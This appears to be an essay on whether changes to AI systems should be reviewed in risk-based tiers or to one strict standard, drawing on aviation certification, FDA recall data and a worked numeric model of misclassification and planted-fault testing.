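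A decade without accidents proves little about the safety of critical software. Suppose 22,000 jets with the same software each fly 3,000 hours a year, for a total of 66 million hours a year. If the software causes one catastrophe per billion hours, the chance of none in ten years is roughly 52%. If it causes two, the chance is still roughly 27%. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) therefore proposes testing the theory behind certification by experiment instead of waiting for failures.

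The record also makes software look safer than it is, because pilots have prevented accidents that software flaws could have caused. In 2005, a failed sensor and a software flaw caused the instruments of a Boeing 777 near Perth to show that it was flying too fast and about to stall at the same time. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and landed safely.

The biggest obstacle to testing whether tiered review does better is the lack of a comparison group. In aviation, everyone assigns review levels by consequence, so nobody can see what would have happened to the same software at another level. Regulators would not let an airline fly software that could destroy an aircraft after only a Level D review, which is meant for software whose failure would have minor effects.

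Levels could still be useful. Graydon and Holloway describe several ways a standard could help besides catching faults, such as keeping incompetent companies out of the business or giving a regulator grounds for demanding a safer design. A strict tier for AI could similarly give a safety officer the power to refuse a release, even if the additional tests found little.

Software security offers an example of a demanding review that missed its purpose. Microsoft spent millions of dollars and about three years having Windows 2000 evaluated under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating software security, at the highest level usually sought for commercial products. Windows Server 2003 had about half Windows 2000's rate of critical vulnerabilities before it had been evaluated at all. The National Research Council, one of whose committee members had worked on this at Microsoft,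 attributed the improvement to steps such as automated code analysis during development. The evaluation had focused on security features, while many of the vulnerabilities came from ordinary coding errors.

### What medical recalls add

The FDA sorts medical devices into regulatory classes by risk, but there seems to be no sound study that compares software recalls across those classes. The closest figures come from an FDA study, cited by the National Research Council, of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998. Faulty software caused 242 of the recalls, and in 192 of those (79%), the manufacturer had introduced the defect while maintaining the software.

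This is a good argument for reviewing changes and not only new products. It doesn't show which changes need the most review, or that an update is riskier than a first release, since the study did not report how many updates went well.

Splitting the recalls by class would be of limited help, because the most dangerous devices get the most scrutiny both before and after sale. A manufacturer is more likely to recall a pacemaker than a thermometer for the same coding error, so high-risk devices could have more recalls per product even if stricter review had made them safer. The counts are also incomplete. A 1986 US government study of over 1,000 device failures found that the FDA had received reports of only 1%.

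### The case for one strict standard

In *Issues in Safety Assurance* (2003), the software engineer Martyn Thomas argued for abolishing integrity levels. He said they rest on the assumptions that the methods recommended for higher levels lead to fewer failures and that those methods cost too much to use at lower levels. He thought there was little evidence for many of the methods. He argued that those that do reduce defects also save money, because avoiding an error is cheaper than finding and fixing it later, so developers should use them for every safety system.

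Thomas also believed that levels make systems less safe. Engineers cannot show by testing that a system meets even the SIL 1 target, so they try to satisfy the list of recommended methods instead. He proposed that developers be required to show that every safety system has the same core set of properties, through independently reviewed proof or statistically valid testing. After any modification, the developer would repeat the whole safety assessment, except for the parts it could prove unnecessary.

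The strongest argument for reviewing all AI behavior changes to one standard is that small edits can have wide effects, so nobody can reliably recognize a dangerous change beforehand. A single standard doesn't depend on that prediction, and it prevents people from arguing that their change belongs in a lower tier.

But a company can rate the consequences of a deployment without predicting what a change will do. This answers the objection for products with a known use, though not for a model that thousands of products share.

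Thomas's argument about cost also applies to only some of the work. Better software doesn't reduce the hours clinicians spend grading conversations, so a company with a limited number of clinicians still has to choose which changes they review.

Thomas would let a developer skip any part of the review it can prove unnecessary, which brings his position closer to tiered review. If a company shows that an edit to the recipe assistant's prompt can't affect the clinic, it doesn't have to repeat the clinic's tests. He would put the burden of proof on the developer, which is a sensible default for tiered review too.

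### The case for tiers based on size

Some companies may prefer to sort changes by size because two people measuring it will get the same answer, while they would rarely agree on consequences. Size also helps predict faults in conventional software, where Bishop observed that the number of faults tends to grow in proportion to a program's length. If the same held for changes, at four faults per thousand lines, a 10-line edit would introduce 0.04 faults on average and a 10,000-line edit would introduce 40.

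This is an advantage when developers add ordinary code around a model, but it is much weaker for changes to the model itself, as the fine-tuning experiments showed. A company could consider both size and consequence, for example by requiring more tests for a large code change than for a small one in the same tier.

### Comparing the schemes on a fixed budget

To estimate how much classification error a tiered scheme can tolerate before a uniform one does better, consider an invented example. A company makes 100 changes a year and has 200 reviewer-days to spend on them. Ten of the changes are grave, meaning that a defect would cause a loss of 100, and the other 90 are minor, with a loss of 1. Each change has a 20% chance of containing a defect.

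Without any review, the grave changes would cause an expected loss of 200 (10 × 0.2 × 100) and the minor ones a loss of 18 (90 × 0.2 × 1), or 218 in all. If the company spends two days on every change and catches 40% of the defects, 60% of that loss, or 130.8, remains.

Tiered review could instead take 11 days for each grave change and one day for each minor one, which also totals 200 days. Suppose the long review catches 90% of defects and the short one 20%. The expected loss is then 20 from the grave changes and 14.4 from the minor ones, for a total of 34.4.

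That assumes the company rates every change correctly. A grave change that gets the short review has an 80% chance of keeping its defect, if it has one, instead of 10%. If this happened to all ten, the loss would rise by 70% of 200, or 140. So if a share *q* of the grave changes goes into the lower tier, and the company doesn't use the days this frees, then:

**expected loss under tiers = 34.4 + 140*q***

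This stays below 130.8 until *q* reaches about 0.69, so the company could misclassify six of its ten grave changes and still do slightly better than with uniform review.

The result depends heavily on how many defects the long review catches. If it catches only 60%, the loss starts at 94.4 and rises by 80*q*, so the break-even falls to about 0.46. If it catches less than about 42%, tiers do worse even with perfect classification. A catch rate of 60% is plausible. German found that independent walkthroughs of avionics code, the most effective technique the engineers used, seemed to find up to 60% of the errors. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for changes to AI models.

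| Scheme | Reviewer-days | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 218 |
| Two days for every change | 200 | 130.8 |
| Tiers by consequence, all rated correctly | 200 | 34.4 |
| The same, with half the grave changes misclassified | 150 | 104.4 |
| Long review for ten changes chosen at random | 200 | 159.1 |
| Long review for every change | 1,100 | 21.8 |

Choosing changes at random for the long review is worse than reviewing them all alike. In this example, the first days of reviewing a change are the most productive, and random selection takes those days from 90 changes without directing the time to the riskier ones. Tiers based on size would do about as badly if size were unrelated to both the chance of a defect and the harm it could do. For tiers to beat uniform review here, the ten changes in the top tier must carry at least 29% of the total expected loss.

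The last row is closest to what Thomas wanted. Reviewing every change strictly reduces the loss to 21.8, and misclassification can't raise it. But it takes 900 more reviewer-days than tiered review. Those days reduce the loss by only 12.6 if the tiered company classifies changes well, and by 82.6 if it misclassifies half its grave changes. One strict standard therefore makes more sense for a company that is bad at judging consequences and can afford the staff.

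Tiers are also less useful when changes have similar consequences. If a defect in a grave change caused a loss of 5 instead of 100, the total loss would be 15.4 under the tiered scheme and 16.8 under the uniform one. That small advantage would disappear once a fifth of the grave changes were misclassified.

Rating changes too high also takes review time away from the serious ones. If cautious staff put ten minor changes in the top tier alongside the ten serious ones, the same 200 days would allow only six days for each long review instead of 11, and reviewers would probably catch fewer of the dangerous defects.

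### Measuring misclassification

A company can estimate *q* by *blind re-rating*. It draws a random sample of past changes and removes the original tier, the author's name and the release date. People outside the product team then rate each change from its description and the record of where the system was used.

Suppose a company put 100 changes in the top tier last year and 900 in the bottom one. The new raters agree that 80 of the 100 belonged in the top tier. They also examine 90 of the 900 and find three more that belonged there. At that rate, about 30 of the 900 were misplaced, so there were about 110 grave changes in all. The company therefore misclassified about 27% of the grave changes, even though only about 3.3% of the bottom tier was misplaced.

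This estimate is rough because it depends on only three cases. The 95% confidence interval for *q* runs from about 7% to just over 50%. The company could narrow it by sampling more heavily where mistakes seem likely, such as among changes that add a tool or that staff approved just before a deadline, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It should also record how much harm each misplaced change could have done, since one misplaced update to a triage system may matter more than five to a refund agent.

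Re-rating can't reveal a harm that both groups of raters overlook. Serious incidents provide a partial check, because investigators can identify the change that caused each one and the tier that reviewed that change.

A company needs to know how well its reviews work before it can estimate *q* from its count of incidents. Suppose the long review catches 90% of defects and the short one 20%. A defect in a grave change is then eight times as likely to be released from the lower tier as from the upper one (80% against 10%). If five of the company's eight serious incidents came from the lower tier, they would fit a *q* of only about 17%, meaning that most grave changes were classified correctly. If the long review catches just 60% of defects, the same incidents suggest a *q* of about 45%, which is almost exactly the break-even point.

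Thomas proposed that an independent party hold the development and operating history of any safety system that could affect the public, so that accident investigators could consult it. AI companies could likewise deposit the review tier, test results and approver's name for each change with an independent party.

### Measuring what each review catches

A company can measure a review's catch rate by planting faults. An engineer adds a known fault to a copy of a change and submits the copy for review without telling the reviewers. The fault might be an instruction that makes a clinic's assistant omit a warning, or a permission that lets an agent pay refunds above its limit. The copy must have no route to real users, because reviewers will miss some of the faults.

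A few planted faults aren't enough to measure the long review's catch rate reliably. If the review finds nine out of ten, its true catch rate could be as low as 56%, at 95% confidence, so the company couldn't tell a review that catches 90% of faults from one that catches 60%. If it finds 45 out of 50, the lower limit rises to 78%. But each planted fault in the top tier would take 11 reviewer-days in the example, so 50 would take 550 reviewer-days, over two and a half times the annual budget. A company would have to spread the planted faults over several years, share results with others, or test parts of the review separately.

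Planted faults are also limited to the kinds their author thought of. A team that had never considered flattery would not plant a flattering model, so its reviewers could score well and still miss one in a real review. Faults from real incidents, including those at other companies, make a better test, as long as the reviewers haven't already learned to recognize them.

Giving the full review to a random sample of low-tier changes can find faults that nobody thought to plant. In the example, each full review takes ten more days than the short one, so five a year would use a quarter of the budget. Even if all five found nothing, up to 45% of low-tier changes might still have a fault that the full review could detect. The reviews can take place after release to avoid delays, but the company must be ready to roll back a change if its review finds a serious fault.

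Daniels suggested a more direct experiment. One team would verify an existing open-source program to Level D. Another would verify the same program to Level C and then do the additional work for Levels B and A, recording how many defects each step found and how much effort it took. Aviation companies seldom have a reason to check one program several times, but an AI developer that keeps its old versions could do this fairly easily. It could give two teams 200 days each to review the same 100 past changes, some with known faults, with one team using tiers and the other using one standard for all changes. Neither team should have seen the changes before.

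The results would be more useful if companies shared them. Graydon and Holloway found that firms are reluctant to release defect data because it could help their competitors or support a lawsuit. They suggested a trusted broker that would collect the data, remove identifying details and pass the rest to researchers. A broker for AI companies would need only each change's tier, the reviewer-days spent on it, and the number of faults found before and after release.
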